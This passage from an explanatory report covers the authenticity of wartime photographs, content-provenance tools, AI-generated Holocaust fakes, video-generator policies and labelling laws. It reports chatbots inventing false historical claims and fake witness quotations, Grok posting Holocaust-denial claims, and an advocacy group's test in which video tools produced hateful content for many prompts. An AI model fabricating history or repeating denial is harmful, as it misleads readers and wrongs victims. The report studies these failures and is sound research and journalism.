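- Two pictures demonstrably showed victims of the NKVD.
- None of the pictures was a forgery.

Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the Austrian museum of contemporary history, reports fewer than 20 wrongly labelled photographs. That is about 1% of the 1,433 in the exhibition, but 735 of those were small portraits of the victims of one mass shooting in Serbia. Without the portraits, the error rate is between 2% and 3%.

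The commission upheld the exhibition's thesis that the army had taken part in the crimes. It accepted a broad definition of involvement that included knowing about a crime or providing transport and supplies for it. This explains much of the difference between its verdict and Ungváry's figure of 10%, which counted only pictures with German soldiers as the perpetrators. According to Deutsche Welle, the commission criticized the presentation for structural mistakes, careless handling of material, and statements that were too sweeping and suggestive. It recommended thoroughly revising the exhibition but keeping the main argument.

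Some captions were wrong because the exhibition's makers had departed from the archive's caption, and others because they had copied it without checking. Archive captions therefore need to be checked too. Arani adds that equally strict checks of other historical exhibitions would probably have found similar error rates.

### The gallows on wheels

One accusation of forgery relied on comparing prints. The exhibition included a photograph of three men hanging from a gallows on wheels, which the organizers had located in "USSR or Poland". Ungváry had found the same scene in a West German picture book from 1964, where one of the men wore a sign reading "I am a coward". He concluded that the men were German deserters, hanged in the last months of the war, and that somebody had retouched the words out of the exhibition's print.

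Arani traced the picture through several collections. The exhibition's print came from an archive in Vienna and had the small format and rough-cut edges typical of German soldiers' private photographs. The sign was unreadable because the photographic paper could not reproduce the strong contrast. It was also unreadable in a second print, found in a wartime album. Another photograph of the same execution, in New York, was dated 9 November 1939.

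The best-documented print came from a Polish woman who had worked in a German-run photo shop in Poznań during the occupation. She had very probably made secret copies of pictures that German customers brought in to develop. Her family kept the print in the city until the 1990s. Arani enlarged it and found that the signs carried two underlined lines of small writing, with clearly more words than "I am a coward".

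The 1964 version was the altered one. Somebody had painted over much of it with a brush and added the words on the sign. Arani concluded that the hanging took place in Poland, and a Polish historian had placed it in a market square in Łódź. The exact wording on the signs is lost.

The Vienna archive had also misidentified its print at first. It received the print from an association of resistance fighters along with pictures of executions in Staraya Russa, Russia, and filed it as one of them. The other pictures in a collection are evidence of where a picture came from, but weaker evidence than a comparison of several prints.

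### Well-documented propaganda

The institute opened a new exhibition in Berlin in November 2001. Its staff told Arani that they had included only photographs whose attribution raised no doubts. The new catalogue had more than three times as many pages as the old one but about 200 fewer photographs.

Arani thinks the selection became worse in one respect. Around half the new pictures came from the propaganda companies, compared with about 20% before. Archives, museums and memorials in eastern Europe supplied half of the first exhibition's pictures but only about 7% of the second's wartime pictures. The propaganda pictures have negatives, named photographers and official captions, whereas a private snapshot of a hanging often has none of these. Strict rules about paperwork may therefore have favoured the perpetrators' account. Arani notes, however, that the curators also used pictures from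 commercial agencies, whose origins they often could not establish.

At Topola, in Serbia, the army shot 2,200 people. The propaganda photographs of the killings show a large, orderly firing squad with a handful of civilians in the background. The photographs are authentic, and the photographer was present, but a viewer who relied on them would badly underestimate the massacre.

### What a signed file can prove

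Provenance gets lost when copies leave the archive, and Content Credentials are an attempt to put some of it inside the file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include software companies, camera makers and AI developers. A camera or program that follows the standard adds a block of data called a manifest, in three steps:

1. It lists statements about the picture, such as when and with what device or program somebody made it, which edits they made, and whether a generative model was involved.
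2. It calculates a hash, a fingerprint of the same kind as a checksum, for the image data and for each statement.
3. It signs the resulting list of hashes with a secret digital key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

Software can later recalculate the hashes and check the signature against the certificate. The check fails if somebody has changed the picture or a statement without signing again. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, creating a history of edits.

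The signer is usually a company that makes the camera, editing program or image generator, rather than the photographer. Its signature shows that one of its products recorded these statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the scene was real. Somebody could photograph a print of a generated picture with a signing camera and get a valid credential. Duranti made the same point about electronic seals and time stamps in 1995, writing that sealing a carelessly made message makes it authentic but not reliable.

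A screenshot lacks the manifest, because the phone saves a new file that contains only what was on the screen. Many platforms also strip such data from uploads.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. The image generator slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can. The pattern usually survives screenshots, compression and light cropping, but heavy editing or running the picture through another generator can destroy it. It holds little information, often only which company's product made the image, and a detector normally recognises only the watermarks it was built for. Developers can also put an identifier in the watermark that links to a stored copy of the manifest.

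| Method | What it records | After a screenshot | What it can show about a photograph from 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The exact data in a file | No longer matches | That the archive's scan has not changed since the first check |
| Content Credentials | Signed statements about origin and edits | Lost, unless a watermark leads to a stored copy | Who made the scan and when, if the archive signed it |
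| Watermark | A hidden mark from an image generator | Usually survives | Nothing if absent, but its presence exposes a fake |

Credentials and watermarks do not show whether an old photograph is authentic. Jeff Widener shot Tank Man on film in 1989, so it has no digital signature from a camera. The same is true of almost every picture in a historical archive, so viewers cannot judge such a picture's authenticity from a missing credential. If platforms encouraged users to distrust unsigned pictures, they would cast doubt on the whole photographic record of the twentieth century.

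An archive could digitally sign its scans. The signature would assure a reader that a file is, say, the Federal Archives' scan of frame 16 from Mogilev, and that nobody has altered it since. Whether frame 16 is really from Mogilev would still depend on negative sleeves, personnel files and the account of how two lorries moved the negatives in 1945.

### Archives' guidance and pilots

The Library of Congress has run a working group on C2PA, called C2PA for G+LAM, for government bodies, libraries, archives and museums since January 2025. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists the group's open questions. The two that matter most for historical photographs are how the standard could document files that never carried credentials and whether archives could use it to certify the copies they put online. In April 2026 the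 group was still collecting examples of use and sending comments to the standard's developers (C2PA for G+LAM, 2026).

Murray and Sternfeld wrote the group's white paper for archivists asking what their institution should do. They neither recommend nor oppose AI, and they doubt that any single standard will be enough. They want institutions to protect a record at three stages: when someone creates it, when someone changes it, including with AI, and when a user sees it. AI makes the second stage hard. An archivist can write down the scanner or editing program used, but a generative model may not produce the same result twice, and outsiders rarely know what its developers trained it on.

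The paper also describes two technical projects. In one of them, ARCHANGEL, which ran from 2017 to 2019, the UK's National Archives and its partners stored digital fingerprints of records on a blockchain, a ledger shared by several institutions so that no single one can secretly rewrite it. The team also developed video fingerprints that, unlike ordinary checksums, still match after the file format changes. The test covered at most 256 minutes of footage, and every participating institution needed the staff and equipment to maintain the system.

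Starling Lab, a joint project of Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, is trying to make the idea routine practice, starting with the foundation's 56,000 testimonies by Holocaust survivors. For new recordings, it uses C2PA to store the time, the place and the device's signature at the moment of capture. Old testimonies are protected only from the day somebody registers them.

This is still far from a rulebook that a small museum could follow. Murray and Sternfeld advise institutions to learn about the problem and work out responses that suit their own resources.

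### Generated pictures among the records

People looking for historical photographs online increasingly find generated ones. An AI selfie of Tank Man once topped Google's results. The Auschwitz Memorial has complained about fakes that reuse its captions, so a search for a victim's name can bring up both the real photograph and a fake.

Checking a single suspect image can take a lot of work. Ebbrecht-Hartmann came across a picture on Facebook of a nurse carrying a smiling girl between barbed-wire fences, followed by other women. The caption named the nurse as Elzbieta Kowalska, a Polish prisoner at the Ravensbrück concentration camp whom the Nazis sent on a death march. Very few photographs of the camp survive. They include 92 in an SS album from 1940 and 1941 and a few from just after the liberation, and the surroundings in both sets look quite different from those in the Facebook picture.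 Other pictures of the "nurse" showed a different face. Ebbrecht-Hartmann found almost nothing about her beyond repeated posts of the same story, and concluded that AI had very probably made the picture.

He could do this because he knew how few photographs of the camp there were to compare it with. For a better-photographed camp, a researcher would have to check thousands of pictures, and finding no match would prove less.

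In the Ynetnews article, he also reports a fear that fakes will contaminate archives until people use the fakes as reference points for what the past looked like. There is little evidence so far that this has happened, but it plausibly could. Somebody might save an unlabelled fake, a local history society might print it in a booklet, and a family might later donate the booklet to an archive, where it would look like a source.

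A visitor to the German Federal Archives once slipped a letter he had written into a genuine volume of Reich Chancellery files, then asked the archivists to confirm its contents. He hoped to profit from a pistol that had supposedly belonged to Hitler. The archivists spotted the fraud at once, but his reasoning was sound, because readers trust a document more when they find it among authentic ones.

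Archives could refuse pictures whose origin nobody can document. This would keep out most generated images, and also many genuine ones. The Polish photo shop worker's print was valuable because her family could explain where it came from, but plenty of wartime snapshots reach archives from people who know nothing about them.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also give people an excuse to reject genuine photographs. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this gives people who deny true events.

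In October 2023 the Israeli government published photographs of burned infants whom it said Hamas had killed in the attack of 7 October. Users ran one of them through AI or Not, a free online detector, which classified it as AI-generated. Screenshots of the result spread on social media as proof of a hoax. Somebody also circulated a version with a puppy in place of the body and claimed it was the original. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the photograph for 404 Media and found no sign that AI had produced it.

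The detector judged the picture by its appearance, as the expert did with the Mogilev stars. Neither method includes checking who took the picture, what else is on the same camera or who has held the file since. The case shows that people dismissed a genuine picture, but not how many changed their minds because of it.

People were calling archival photographs fake before AI. Critics of the army exhibition wrote to the Federal Archives that certain pictures must be fakes because a soldier seemed to have a perm, which nobody could get at the front, or because a shadow fell the wrong way. They hardly ever asked about the writing on the back. Actual retouching had raised similar doubts in July 1941, when two Leipzig newspapers printed the same photograph of children in the Soviet Union, one with a third figure added. The SS security service reported that the discrepancy had badly shaken readers'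 trust in photographs, and that many now viewed other pictures from the Soviet Union with some scepticism.

In 2025, people were calling the Auschwitz Memorial's photographs AI-generated, so Murray and Sternfeld seem too optimistic when they write that public distrust of digital images has not yet reached heritage institutions. Archives can answer such accusations better than almost anyone, if the accusers are willing to look at the evidence.

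Buchmann presented his findings on the Mogilev photographs at a conference in the summer of 1999 and then published them in an archivists' journal. According to Arani, the newspapers reporting the alleged forgeries ignored both the talk and the article, and much of the public came to believe that the exhibition had shown fakes. The negatives are still in the Federal Archives, and anyone can ask to see enlargements of the frames in which the men sew on their stars. Someone who read the headlines in 1999 but never saw those frames may still remember the stars as a forgery.

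## What video generators allow and what the law requires

Archivists can show that the Mogilev photographs are genuine, but they can't stop anyone from generating a new scene of Mogilev. The companies that run video generators can refuse such requests, and lawmakers can require those companies or their users to label the resulting videos. Neither group has written many rules specifically about history, so a false scene from 1944 mostly falls under general rules on deception, hatred, real people's likenesses and the labelling of AI content.

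### What developers forbid

The table compares OpenAI's rules for Sora 2 at the app's launch on 30 September 2025 with Google's rules for its Veo generator. Google's users must follow a general policy on prohibited uses of AI, which the company revised in December 2024.

| | Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Veo (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Living public figures | Blocked unless the person had agreed | Users may not impersonate anyone in order to deceive |
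| Dead public figures | Allowed at first | The ban on deceptive impersonation covers the dead too |
| Historical events and atrocities | No separate rule, only general bans on hateful and graphic content | No separate rule. Google bans hate speech but may make exceptions for educational, documentary or artistic work |
| Uploaded photographs | Blocked if they showed a realistic person | Users of the Gemini app could animate their own photographs from July 2025 |
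| Marks on the video | A visible moving watermark and Content Credentials | An invisible watermark called SynthID and, for most users, a visible one |
| Availability | Closed in 2026 | Still on offer when Sora closed |

Neither company mentioned Holocaust denial by name, although a denialist video would normally break the ban on hatred.

Google's rule on impersonation depends on the user's intention, which a generator can rarely infer from a request. Someone who asks for a black-and-white clip of a curly-haired girl on a tricycle in 1930s Berlin might be illustrating a novel. The girl becomes a fake victim of Auschwitz only when the user posts the clip with a name and a story on Facebook, where the developer has no control.

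The block on uploading realistic people was more useful, since it would have stopped a Sora user from animating the Auschwitz Memorial's photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong. It didn't stop users from generating invented prisoners from a written description. Within days of Sora's release, 404 Media reported that several websites were offering to remove the visible watermark.

Developers can also block their tools from showing real events. Since August 2023 the Chinese government has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". When the technology site TechCrunch tried Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, in July 2024, it would not produce a clip of the Tiananmen Square protests. A rule against depicting sensitive events would suit a government that wants people to forget them.

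### Martin Luther King on Sora

OpenAI's exception for dead public figures caused problems almost immediately. People downloaded Sora a million times in less than five days, according to the law journal article *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), and many of them made videos of dead celebrities, including Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking. Martin Luther King Jr. became the best-known case. The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions* describes realistic clips in which King stole from a grocery shop, sped away from the police, made crude or racist remarks, and wrestled with Malcolm X.

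King's daughter Bernice King called the use of her father's image "demeaning, disjointed", as Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune, and asked on Instagram for the videos to stop. On 16 October 2025, about two weeks after the release, OpenAI and King's estate said in a joint statement that OpenAI had paused all videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

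OpenAI partly defended its original rule, saying there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, the company also invited representatives of other dead public figures to ask for the same treatment.

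OpenAI had moved from allowing videos of every dead celebrity to allowing videos of each one until someone with authority complained. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, criticises this approach because the King videos had already spread by the time the company acted. Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, asked why developers were not acting with the same conscience and care "that they'd want for their own families".

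An opt-out of this kind works for people like King, who has an incorporated estate and a famous daughter. Most people whom the Nazis murdered have no one to make the request, and an invented victim has no family to make it. The opt-out also covers only a person, not an event, so a user who could no longer generate King could still generate the March on Washington with a different speaker. A complete block also stops honest uses, such as a teacher's reconstruction of a speech that nobody filmed.

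OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, as AP (2026) reported, so nobody will find out how well the company's stronger safeguards would have worked in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the decision to cost, because the app used a great deal of scarce computing power and made no profit. OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT. Sora's app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API, through which other companies' software used the model.

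Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported the end of a billion-dollar deal with Disney. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by the videos had received no redress. The clips remain wherever users reposted them. OpenAI tells users in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* that it will eventually delete all data connected with their use of the app. At launch, it had said that it could trace a video back to Sora with internal search tools. If it deletes the stored videos, it may no longer be able to do this for a clip that has lost its watermark and credentials.

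### Rights over the likeness of the dead

Long before Sora, King's family sued a company that sold plastic busts of him, and in 1982 the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled in their favour. The court held that the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness, continues after death in Georgia. Other American states have their own rules, and many give the dead no such right.

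California protects a dead person's likeness for 70 years, but only if it had commercial value when the person died or gained it because of the death. Since January 2025, heirs can also sue anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording without consent, for damages of at least $10,000. The legislature made exceptions for documentary, historical and satirical works. It is up to the courts to decide whether the developer of a video generator counts as the maker of a video that a user requested.

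Even in California, few victims of the Holocaust would qualify for protection. Hardly any were celebrities, and for someone who died in Auschwitz in 1942, it would have expired in 2012.

German law gives relatives control over published pictures of a dead person for only ten years after the death. Disparaging the memory of the dead is also a crime, and prosecutors can act without a complaint from relatives if the person died as a victim of Nazi rule and the insult relates to that. The criminal law would cover a video mocking a murdered child, but probably not the birthday cake that spammers invented for Léon Gorfinkel, which falsifies his life without insulting him.

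### Tests of what the systems produce

A developer's written rules do not show what its product will make. In 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 antisemitic, extremist or otherwise hateful prompts to four video tools: Veo 3, the first and second versions of Sora, and Hedra's Character-3. The tools produced videos for at least 40% of the prompts. The newer Sora refused more often than the older one, so refusal rates evidently depend on how much work a developer puts into them. But most of the prompts were openly hateful, and an invented, sentimental scene in a concentration camp would pass almost any filter for hateful content.

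There is more detailed evidence about text. In *High-Risk Memories*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) tested how three chatbots answered questions about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War. They chose Ukraine because people there and in neighbouring countries dispute this history, and because the Russian government uses it to justify its current war.

The researchers wrote 74 questions about the murder of Jews and the killing of Poles and Ukrainians, such as how many people had died and who was responsible. They put each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian to ChatGPT, Bing Chat (now Copilot) and Google's Bard (now Gemini), starting a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They compared the 666 answers with facts and interpretations drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts. Two people coded a quarter of the answers separately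 and agreed almost completely.

Even the best combinations of chatbot and language matched the experts only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian matched them around 30% of the time or less. The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, which Bard and ChatGPT answered accurately about 70% of the time in English. Answers about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, were usually accurate, but the chatbots did worse on lesser-known killings such as the one in Liubar. They did worst on questions about violence against Ukrainians, and ChatGPT got none of these fully right in Ukrainian.

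Many answers also contained unrequested details. More than half of Bard's included invented or false claims, some with quotations from witnesses who never existed. One false claim was that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, who collaborated with the Nazis for a time, had personally rejected Nazi ideas. Another was that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom of 1941.

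Makhortykh and colleagues also counted moral judgements, such as calling an event a "dark chapter" or urging readers to remember it. These appeared in more than half of ChatGPT's English and Russian answers, but in only 20% to 25% of Bing Chat's. They appeared in over 80% of Bard's English answers about particular massacres of Poles, but about a quarter as often in its Russian answers. Two people who asked about the same massacre could get quite different ideas of how grave it was.

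The researchers collected these answers in September 2023, and the products they tested have since changed, so the figures are a poor guide to how often chatbots make mistakes in late 2026. They also asked each question only once, although chatbots can give different answers to the same question. The 74 questions were divided among several topics, so a result of 0% may rest on only a few of them. Errors were most common for obscure events, where readers are least able to notice them, and that pattern may have lasted even if the percentages have changed. A new test with current models would be easy to run.

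Image generators can fail in other ways. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it showed German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. Makhortykh and colleagues also cite research in which image generators made the recent past look more uniform than it was.

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* examines videos and pictures that reach the public. CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that its staff had confirmed as antisemitic. Almost all dated from June 2025 or later. The 307 posts had over 30 million views in total.

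Of the 307 posts, 66 were about the Holocaust, and these usually mocked it rather than denying it. Posts that stayed online tended to use coded language, humour or a tag such as "#satire". The platforms eventually removed 63.5% of all 307 posts, but some had hundreds of thousands or millions of views by then. TikTok removed 88.2% of the posts on its service, Meta 67%, YouTube 28.1% and X 20%.

CyberWell looked only at posts its staff had already found, so its figures don't show how common such material is or how often the generators blocked requests for it. They do suggest what each company removes and what it allows. Meta took down two-thirds of the hateful posts, yet told the Auschwitz Memorial that the invented victims on "90's History" broke none of its rules.

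### Marking and labelling in the European Union

Lawmakers have mostly required people to disclose that AI made historical fakes, rather than restricting what the fakes show. The most far-reaching example is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers have to mark generated images, video, sound and text so that software can detect that they are AI-generated. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system. Deployers have to tell the public when they show a deep fake. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, somebody who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer.

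Whether a false historical picture is a deep fake depends on guidelines that the European Commission published on 20 July 2026. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* lists four criteria, and a picture or clip has to meet all of them:

- It noticeably resembles its subject.
- The subject exists or could plausibly exist.
- The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event.
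- People could falsely take the result for something authentic or truthful.

The Commission changed the second criterion late in the drafting. The final text covers subjects that "could have plausibly existed", according to *Projects & Resources* from the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. Under that wording, the image of the curly-haired girl on the tricycle is very probably a deep fake, even though she never lived. The law firm Covington explained in its analysis of the draft guidelines that whether the person who posted the image meant to deceive anyone does not matter.

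Other altered depictions face looser rules. Creators of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need to disclose the use of AI only in a way that does not spoil the work. This would probably help makers of "history POV" videos. Providers need not mark the output of standard editing, including technical enhancement. This exemption clearly covers removing scratches. It is less clear whether it covers software that sharpens a blurred face by inventing its features, because its makers also describe it as enhancement.

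A spammer who earns money from invented prisoners is unlikely to qualify for the personal exemption. The Act also applies to users outside the EU if people inside it see the output, so a page run from Pakistan can be in breach. Enforcement would be difficult, because an authority in Germany would have to identify the person behind a page that may still carry the name of a pub in England, and then collect a fine abroad. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which threatens Google but is unlikely to deter somebody who earns $10 a day.

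Providers of systems on the market before August received four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks. The extension was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the package as largely cosmetic and says that Brussels only gave itself more time.

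Ball (2026) objects, on more practical grounds, in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a person who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only a detector can read. The law relies on the deployer to inform that person, and the deployer is often the spammer.

The Commission also published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 with practical steps for complying with Article 50. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important yardstick for judging compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). Meta had accepted the code by 1 August, according to De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026). This is a notable change, since Meta had ignored the memorials' complaints for months, but Article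 50 binds the company as a maker of AI tools, not as the host of other people's posts.

A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, and it lists prominent marking of deep fakes as one way to reduce them. Regulators can act against a platform that does too little overall, but a single unlabelled picture of a camp is not in itself a breach.

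### Labelling laws elsewhere

Other governments have divided the work differently, and some give platforms a much larger share of it.

| Law | Applies from | Developer | Platform | Person who posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Adds a machine-readable mark | No labelling duty under this article | Labels deep fakes, unless the use is personal |
| China, labelling measures | September 2025 | Adds visible and hidden marks | Checks files for marks and labels suspected AI content | Declares AI content |
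| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Labels generated content | None as host | None for ordinary users |
| India, amended IT Rules | February 2026 | Labels content and embeds data about its origin | The largest services ask users for declarations and check them | Declares AI content on the largest services |
| California, AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | Adds a hidden mark, offers a visible one and provides a free detector | Large platforms show data on origin from 2027 | None |

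The Chinese rules come closest to tracking a picture from the generator to the viewer, because platforms have to check for the mark that the developer added. They would catch many of the unlabelled clips that Possin found on Facebook. But the Chinese government also decides which history the generators may show, so labels there don't guarantee that unlabelled pictures are honest about the past.

California requires developers to provide a free detector, which partly answers Ball's objection because a suspicious reader could at least check a file. But the law covers only developers with more than a million monthly users, and each company's detector normally recognises only that company's marks. None of the five laws requires a label to explain what is false, although specific corrections worked better than vague notices in experiments.

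### Laws against denial

Laws against Holocaust denial regulate what people say about the past. In Germany, anyone who publicly approves of, denies or plays down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace faces up to five years in prison. France has punished denial since 1990, with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish denial or gross trivialisation of genocide that is likely to incite violence or hatred. In 2022, Canada made it a crime to wilfully promote antisemitism by denying the Holocaust. The US constitution protects people who deny the Holocaust.

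The laws apply to the person who makes the statement, whether in writing or with a video generator. A platform in the EU can also become liable if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up. It is less clear what happens when software composes the denial itself. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection against typhus, an old claim of Holocaust deniers. Prosecutors in Paris added the posts to an existing investigation of X.

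Most AI-generated pictures of camps fall outside these laws because they affirm that the Holocaust happened and are meant to arouse sympathy for the victims. But Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, has pointed to pictures of well-fed prisoners that seem designed to suggest that the camps "weren't really that bad". A German court might regard such a picture as playing down genocide, but prosecutors would have to show that its maker meant it that way, and an image generator may make prisoners look healthy because most people in its training pictures do.

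### The memorials' open letter

The German memorials asked platforms to deal with false history as such, which neither kind of law requires. Memorial sites affected by the fakes initiated *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), and the Digital History and Memory network drafted it. It appeared on 13 January. The first signatories included Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, Dachau, the Arolsen Archives and the Jewish Museum Berlin. Dozens of other institutions joined them, some from Austria and Belgium.

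They argued that these posts come from content farms that want clicks and from people who want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. Both benefit from algorithms that favour emotional material whether or not it is true. The signatories did not oppose AI in historical education, but they feared that viewers who keep seeing fakes will come to question genuine documents as well. They gave no figures for this, though the Auschwitz Memorial had already seen comments doubting genuine documents under its own posts.

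They made five demands of platform operators:

1. Act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it.
2. Let users report such content as misinformation.
3. Exclude the accounts that spread it from all schemes for earning money.
4. Label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing.
5. Work with memorials, archives and experts to improve detection.

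The third demand addresses the cause of most of the posts, which people make for money, and a platform can meet it without judging every picture. The first is the hardest to carry out because a moderator would have to know which photographs of a given camp exist, as Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann did in the case of the Ravensbrück nurse. The fourth is stricter than the AI Act because it puts the duty on the platform, but it could lead platforms to remove a family's restored photograph that nobody had labelled as restored.

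All five were addressed to platforms, not to the developers of the generators. This is understandable, since the memorials could see the posts on Facebook but could seldom tell which tool had made them. Only one of the 50 images in Possin's collection carried an AI provider's watermark.

Two weeks later, Iris Groschek of the Hamburg memorials told the news agency AFP that TikTok had replied, according to a report published by CBS News. TikTok said it wanted to exclude the accounts from its earnings programme and introduce automated checks. No American company, including Meta, had answered. Wolfram Weimer, the German culture minister, backed the call for labels and removals, said nobody should make money from such pictures, and reminded the platforms of their duties under the Digital Services Act.

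In Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), Jan-Hinrik Schmidt, a media researcher in Hamburg, explained the platforms' silence. He thinks they have little interest in regulating any content at present, because Donald Trump and others in the United States readily condemn moderation as an attack on free speech. Money may also matter, since posts that hold people's attention sell advertising. Possin and Summers were still finding fake camp scenes and fake portraits of survivors on Facebook in the summer of 2026.

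The German government has since put money into protecting the originals, announcing €100,000 for the Global Authentic Memory Initiative on 23 October 2026. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, added €300,000. According to Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*, an archive will attach a digital fingerprint, a time stamp and its own signature to each scan, so that anyone can later check where the file came from and whether it has changed. The memorials at Dachau and Flossenbürg ran the first pilots. Hesse (2026), in *Google.org und Bundesregierung fördern Schutz vor KI-Fälschungen*, says the project will be open and not tied to any one manufacturer.

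The initiative would help an archive defend a genuine photograph against people who call it a fake. It meets none of the five demands, and the fakes would still circulate beside the signed scans. The sum is also small, and it comes from a company that makes one of the leading video generators.

### International recommendations

UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, warned about the problem in June 2024 in *AI and the Holocaust*, a report with the World Jewish Congress. Its examples included chatbots that described events that never took place, such as a campaign of mass drownings, and an app in which users could talk to simulated Nazi leaders. UNESCO urged governments to carry out its non-binding 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states had adopted. It asked developers to work with historians, survivors and their descendants, and Jewish communities when designing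 their systems.

The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body with 35 member countries, has a 2013 working definition that covers Holocaust distortion as well as denial. It includes minimising the number of victims and blaming Jews for their own murder. In 2021, before the current video generators existed, the alliance published recommendations to governments on countering distortion, including better monitoring, training for officials and support for archives and memorial sites.

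The Alliance's definition of distortion refers to "intentional efforts to excuse or minimize the impact of the Holocaust". Wagner's well-fed prisoners fit this definition if their makers deliberately played down that impact. Spammers who invent victims only to earn money have no such intention, so a platform that removed only what the Alliance defines as distortion could leave most of the invented victims online.

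Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that AI systems should refuse questions about atrocities when they lack the information to answer properly. They also want a common standard for how systems present such events, so that a system doesn't draw a moral lesson from one massacre and give only a list of dates for another. They add that somebody would first have to decide how an AI system should handle the subject of genocide.

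## Which rules developers could adopt

Developers already forbid hatred, gore and deceptive impersonation whatever the subject, so a special rule for images of the past needs its own justification. The case for one has four premises:

1. Altered depictions change what some viewers remember or believe.
2. Notices do not fully undo the change.
3. False pictures of atrocities also wrong the victims and help people who deny the crimes.
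4. The developer can act before an image spreads.

### Small effects on many viewers

In experiments, altered depictions changed some people's answers, but the changes were mostly small, and nobody has shown that they last. In the film-remake experiment, written descriptions misled about as many people as deepfake clips did. If text misleads people as much as pictures do, a developer that restricts pictures to protect memory should also restrict false text, but nobody could check every sentence about the past.

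Even if an image causes a memory error in only one viewer in fifty, that is a large number of people when millions see it. Someone who has never heard of a particular prisoner also has no earlier memory to compare with a fake. The lack of long-term studies is not evidence that the effects fade. But this uncertainty more easily justifies measures that impose little on users, such as labels, than refusals, which burden honest users every time.

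Memorial staff believe they can already see the effects. Iris Groschek told CBS News that the pictures have "very concrete consequences for how people perceive the Nazi era". Jens-Christian Wagner said that trivialising the Holocaust has affected the attitudes of some younger visitors, particularly those from rural parts of eastern Germany. He added that far-right thinking dominates there, so these visitors may have picked up their attitudes from people around them rather than from AI-generated pictures.

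### Films also invent scenes

Notices don't remove all of a picture's influence, but the same is probably true of notices on historical films. A line saying that a film is based on true events doesn't tell viewers which scenes the writers made up. Actors have played the dead since the early days of cinema, and nobody expects camera makers to prevent it. Anyone who wants to restrict generated historical scenes because notices are imperfect has to explain why directors may still stage such scenes with actors.

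Documentary-makers and critics spent much of 2026 arguing about AI-generated footage. Netflix's series *The American Experiment*, about the founding of the United States, contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. POV Magazine's *What Place Does Artificial Intelligence Have in Documentaries?* (2026) reports that Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, praised the work as "twice as fast and at half the cost". Netflix says AI let film-makers create bigger crowds and historical battles. The magazine's writer thinks viewers would have little reason to question brief shots of crowds between interviews with real politicians.

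Ava DuVernay used AI to animate archival photographs in *14th*, a documentary about the constitutional amendment that guarantees birthright citizenship. In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI*, she says that her team invented no person and put no words in anyone's mouth, and that viewers felt "closer to that time in history". Three days later, the magazine published a reply by the critic Monica Castillo, *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest*. She called the effect ghoulish and argued that DuVernay could have left the photographs still or hired actors for the scenes, which were mostly of Black social clubs and school groups.

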